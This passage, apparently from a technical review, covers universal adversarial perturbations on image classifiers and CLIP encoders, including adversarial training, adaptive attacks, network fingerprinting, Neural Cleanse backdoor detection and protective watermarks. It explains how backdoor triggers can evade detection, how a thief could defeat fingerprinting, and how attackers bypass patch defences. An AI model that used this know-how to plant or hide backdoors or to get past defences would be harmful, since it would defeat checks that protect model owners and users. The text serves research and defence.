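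They explain the reversal by what each kind of attack can do. A perturbation made for one image can weaken existing structure, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add parts of the target scene. A universal perturbation is the same for every image, so it can't cancel edges whose positions vary and has to add structure instead. Shared training therefore makes a network robust to added structure but not to erased structure. This fits the finding that universal perturbations act as evidence for a wrong answer. However, the explanation rests on a few illustrations, and the team measured the universal attacks on only 16 test images.

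### Updating the network and the perturbation together

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, keep a single perturbation throughout training. They treat training as a game between the weights w and the pattern v:

min over w, max over v of (1/N) · Σ over i of l(w, x_i + v), with v within the limit ε

For each batch, the method takes one step that changes the weights to lower the loss and one that changes the pattern to raise it. Training takes about twice as long as usual. A faster version gets both gradients from the same calculation and adds almost no training time.

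In the most effective version, each update moves every value of the pattern by the full limit ε, so with a limit of 8, a value can go from +8 to 0 and then to −8 in two batches. Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a pattern updated a little at a time can keep up with the changing weights, but these updates are large. The pattern is therefore closer to a fresh attack on the last few batches than to a slowly refined universal perturbation, which makes the two methods more alike than they first appear.

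The table gives accuracy for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8. Shafahi and colleagues computed the attacks separately for each trained network.

| Training | Clean images | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, one step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial training | 93.5% | 91.8% |
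| Universal adversarial training, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The network with seven-step adversarial training lost the least accuracy to the attack, about one percentage point. Universal training performs better overall because it loses much less accuracy on clean images and needs about a quarter of the computation.

Universal training reduced clean accuracy more on ImageNet. With a perturbation limit of 10, it raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% but lowered its clean accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%. The version that uses less computation reached only 28.3% under attack, with a clean accuracy of 48.4%. For ResNet-101, a much larger network, accuracy under attack rose from 7.2% to 74.4%.

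The perturbations that still work after training also look different. Those for a hardened AlexNet had little of the clear geometric structure found in those for an ordinary one. When Shafahi and colleagues allowed very large changes to single images, the attacks on their robust network added recognisable characteristics of another class. Mummadi and colleagues similarly saw the target street appear in their strongest universal perturbations. Successful attacks on a hardened network seem to need content that a person would also recognise, as we would expect if training had removed much of the network's reliance on non-robust features.

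### Adversarially trained CLIP encoders

Repeating CLIP's original training with adversarial attacks would be very expensive, so developers usually fine-tune an existing encoder. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) credits TeCoA as the first method of this kind. TeCoA perturbs images and trains the image encoder to match them to the text embeddings of their class labels. FARE, a later method, doesn't use labels.

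Huang and colleagues tested one encoder of each kind against their X-Transfer patterns. Both encoders had trained on perturbations of at most 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. The table shows the relative drop in zero-shot classification performance, averaged over eight datasets. The last column shows the drop for the nine ordinary encoders, with patterns from the pool of 64.

| Type of pattern | FARE | TeCoA | Ordinary encoders |
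|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity limit | 13.4% | 6.6% | 75.6% |
| l2 limit | 58.3% | 27.0% | 89.7% |
| Patch | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

The encoders resisted l-infinity patterns with a limit of 12, six times the size they had trained on. This is less surprising given that they had trained on perturbations fitted to each image, since a universal pattern has to be much larger to do the same harm. The patch harmed them as much as it harmed encoders with no defence, which Huang and colleagues attribute to training against only one kind of limit. Pintor and colleagues had found much the same with patches on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

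The l-infinity result may also overstate the two encoders' robustness. Huang and colleagues made the patterns without using either encoder's weights, and an attacker who had those weights would probably do better. The relative drop also compares each encoder with its own clean score, which adversarial fine-tuning tends to lower.

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) aims to make CLIP models robust without first adversarially training a source model. An ordinary CLIP model resists adversarial images made on CLIP models of other architectures, so the paper uses it as a teacher for the vulnerable model. When ViT-B/16 was the teacher and ViT-B/32 the student, the student's performance on clean images fell substantially, and the paper proposes a modified procedure to prevent this. The approach depends on the two models having different weaknesses, so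 X-Transfer, which targets weaknesses shared by many CLIP encoders, would be a demanding test.

According to the overview *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), other defences for CLIP either adapt the weights while the model is in use or clean up the input without changing the weights.

### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack against it. One early proposal put a second network in front of the classifier to remove universal perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues point out that this assumes the attacker doesn't know about the second network. An attacker who does know can use an adaptive attack, computing a perturbation that fools both networks.

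Sun and colleagues used entropy measurements to show that a few units dominate the deep layers on perturbed images, then based a defence called Democratic Training on this finding. It alters clean images to lower the entropy in one deep layer, then fine-tunes the network to label these images correctly. This trains the network to rely on many features instead of a dominant few. The defender needs at most 5% of the training data, and doesn't need universal perturbations or knowledge of the attacker's target. Repairing a network took 19 minutes on average.

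The table compares it with other defences against targeted universal perturbations. TRADES is a form of adversarial training, DensePure removes noise from several copies of the image and takes a vote, and selective feature regeneration adds layers that repair vulnerable features.

| Defence | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 12.6% | – |
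| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| TRADES | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11 points |
| DensePure | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12 points |
| Selective feature regeneration | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten known perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| Clipping feature norms | 55.9% | 15.0% | −7 points |

Clipping feature norms defends against patches, which tend to produce abnormally large activations. It did little against universal perturbations here, so they evidently don't depend on such activations. Fine-tuning on ten known perturbations again left a sizeable weakness, even though Sun and colleagues told the defender which class the attacker would target.

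Some of these numbers don't fit together, so small differences between rows mean little. The adversarial training results are averages over six networks, and no six networks in the study averaged more than about 85% on clean images before any defence. After losing 11 points, they would average at most about 74%, so they could not have averaged 81.6% under attack unless the study calculated the two figures on different networks or images.

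A perturbation that rarely produces the attacker's label can also cause many other errors. On VGG-19, Democratic Training cut targeted success from 70.1% to 7.7%, but accuracy under attack recovered only to 43.1%, about a third lower than the roughly 66% on clean images.

More importantly, Sun and colleagues computed the perturbations for their main tests on the unrepaired networks. The VGG-F experiment shows why this matters, because its 76.2% came from a new perturbation computed after the defence was in place. An attacker with the repaired weights could look for a universal perturbation that keeps the entropy high, and the main tests don't show how well that would work.

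The evidence on adaptive attacks is better for patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested several defences against attackers with full knowledge of them. PAD held up, while SAC was easy to bypass. SAC trains a network to find the patch so that it can be masked out, and an attacker can use that network's gradients to make a patch it fails to detect. PAD looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and differ from them in image quality, and it is harder for an attacker to get a gradient from this method.

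Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, were relatively robust because they detect properties that patches need to be effective. Zmask detects excessive activation, and Jedi detects image regions with high entropy, meaning irregular pixel values. (This is different from the entropy of a layer's activations, which universal perturbations lower.) A patch without these properties can evade the defence, but it is a weaker attack. Even so, according to the comparison, adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. Its results concern visible patches on object detectors, so they don't show that PAD would detect a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

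### Recognising a copied network

A company that sells access to a network may suspect that a competitor has copied it, perhaps by training a new network on the original's outputs. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes using universal perturbations as evidence of copying. A copy inherits much of the original's decision boundary, so a perturbation made for the original should affect the copy in much the same way.

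To test whether a suspect network was copied from their own, a network's owner computes a universal perturbation on the original and adds it to a set of chosen images. They then send the clean and perturbed images to the suspect network and record the changes in its outputs as a fingerprint. Another network, trained on examples of copied and independent networks, scores how similar this fingerprint is to the original's.

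The fooling rate alone is not enough to identify a copied network. The 2017 perturbation for VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 almost as often as it fooled VGG-16, so VGG-19 could easily be mistaken for a copy by that measure. The full outputs contain much more information, including which wrong answers the perturbation makes more likely and by how much.

Peng and colleagues report identifying copies, including modified ones, with over 99.99% confidence from 20 fingerprints. That figure reflects how clearly the copied and independent networks in their experiments differed, so it doesn't measure how often false accusations would occur in real disputes, where the suspect may resemble the original for innocent reasons. For example, two companies that fine-tune the same public encoder could easily end up with similar fingerprints though neither copied the other.

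A thief could use the training methods described above to evade the test. Adversarial training changes how a network responds to universal perturbations, so it could make the stolen network's fingerprint harder to recognize, though it would require extra computation and somewhat reduce accuracy.

### Searching for a planted trigger

A backdoor trigger resembles a universal perturbation that someone has deliberately trained into a network. Huang and colleagues make the comparison from the other side, describing their targeted patterns as triggers that work without any tampering during training. *Neural Cleanse* (2019) uses the resemblance to detect backdoors. For each label y, it searches for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise:

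E over x of [ L( (1 − m) · x + m · p, y ) ] + λ · ‖m‖₁

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much the pattern replaces the image there. The first term favors patterns that make the network classify any image as y, and the second, the sum of the mask's values, favors small masks. Every label has some universal trigger, but in a clean network it usually has to be fairly large. If a trigger has been planted, the search can find an unusually small mask for its target label.

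The method identifies unusually small masks by comparing each mask's size with the median. Suppose five labels need masks of size 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the typical distance from it (the median of the five distances) is 10. The method multiplies this distance by about 1.48, a standard correction, to get about 14.8, and flags any mask that is more than twice that distance below the median. It therefore flags the mask of size 20, which is 5.4 times the corrected distance below the median, but not the mask of size 90, which is only 0.7 times that distance below.

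In the original tests, on networks for digits, traffic signs and faces, the method flagged every backdoored network and none of the clean ones. It then removed most of the backdoor's effect by training the network on images that included some with the recovered trigger added and their correct labels kept. Nearly the same procedure failed on VGG-F, but it works better here because the defender has to remove one planted weakness rather than an open-ended set of natural ones.

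Later backdoors evade the search by breaking its assumptions. If a trigger is large, varies from image to image, or works only on images of one class, there is no small universal trigger to find. The planted-trojan benchmark of Casper and colleagues included both whole-image styles and triggers limited to one class. If most labels have triggers, the median becomes small and no label stands out. The search can also raise a false alarm on a clean network with a strong dominant label, because a small pattern may be enough to produce that label.

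### Patterns that help recognition

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2021), in *Unadversarial Examples*, design patches and surface textures that make a network more confident in an object's correct label. They use the same gradients as an attacker, but to lower the loss instead of raising it. The method is useful when one party controls both the object and the camera system, as when a company designs a landing pad for its own drones.

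The patterns improved recognition of ImageNet photographs, including ones degraded by noise, blur or fog. They also improved recognition of simulated vehicles in bad weather and, when printed and placed on toy vehicles, recognition of those toys through a real camera.

An unadversarial patch is mathematically close to the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues, but its target is the correct label. An unadversarial patch for a car may therefore also make a network detect a car where there is none. Someone could then attack the network by copying the patch from the vehicle and sticking it on a wall.

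The method also fits the object's pattern to a particular network, so the owner might have to repaint the object after updating the network. A pattern made on a pool of networks, as X-Transfer's are, might remain effective through more updates. Salman and colleagues demonstrated the method on ImageNet classifiers of the time, so their results are little evidence of how well it would work with current encoders.

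Perturbations that lower the training loss can also protect photographs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) includes a method from 2021, EM, that adds error-minimising patterns to photographs before their owner publishes them. In one version, all images of a class share one pattern. A network trained on these photographs can reach a low loss by learning the patterns, so it learns little about what the photographs show.

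### Watermarks against face editing

*CMUA-Watermark* (2022) describes a faint universal perturbation that people can add to their portraits before posting them. If someone then uses a face-editing network on the portrait, for example to change the person's hair or age, the result is visibly distorted. The same perturbation protects any number of portraits, so users don't have to compute a new one for each photograph.

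The search goes through four editing networks in turn (StarGAN, AttGAN, AGGAN and HiSD) and merges the patterns found for different faces and networks. A pattern that strongly disrupts one network can weaken the effect on another, so the search also adjusts the step size for each. The finished watermark distorted most edits by all four networks.

"Cross-model" has a narrower meaning here than in the transfer tests on foundation models. The optimisation included all four networks, so success on them shows that one pattern can exploit several known networks at once, but not that it would disrupt a fifth. As with the representation-space attacks on several classifiers, a search can combine weaknesses specific to each network without finding one they share.

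All four networks are also older generators that edit a face in one pass. Many newer editors are diffusion models, which work over many steps, and the original results don't show that the watermark affects them. Researchers have since made perturbations for diffusion models. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* lists AdvDM, Anti-DreamBooth and StyleProtect, among others, as black-box but "non-adaptive". In security research, "non-adaptive" normally means the opponent doesn't adjust to the protection. But someone determined to edit a portrait can blur it, compress it or run it through a noise remover first.

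A fingerprint is useful only if independently trained networks respond differently to the same perturbation, while a cross-model watermark is most useful if they all fail on it. Both can work because a network has many universal perturbations, some closely fitted to it and others effective on many networks. The owner of a network can compute a fingerprinting perturbation on that network alone and compare responses in detail, but the maker of a watermark has to search across many networks for what they have in common.

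Watermarking portraits is harder over time than fingerprinting a network. A fingerprint has to survive only the changes a thief makes to the stolen network. Developers can keep training new editing networks, including on watermarked faces, but the watermark on a portrait can't change once the portrait is published.
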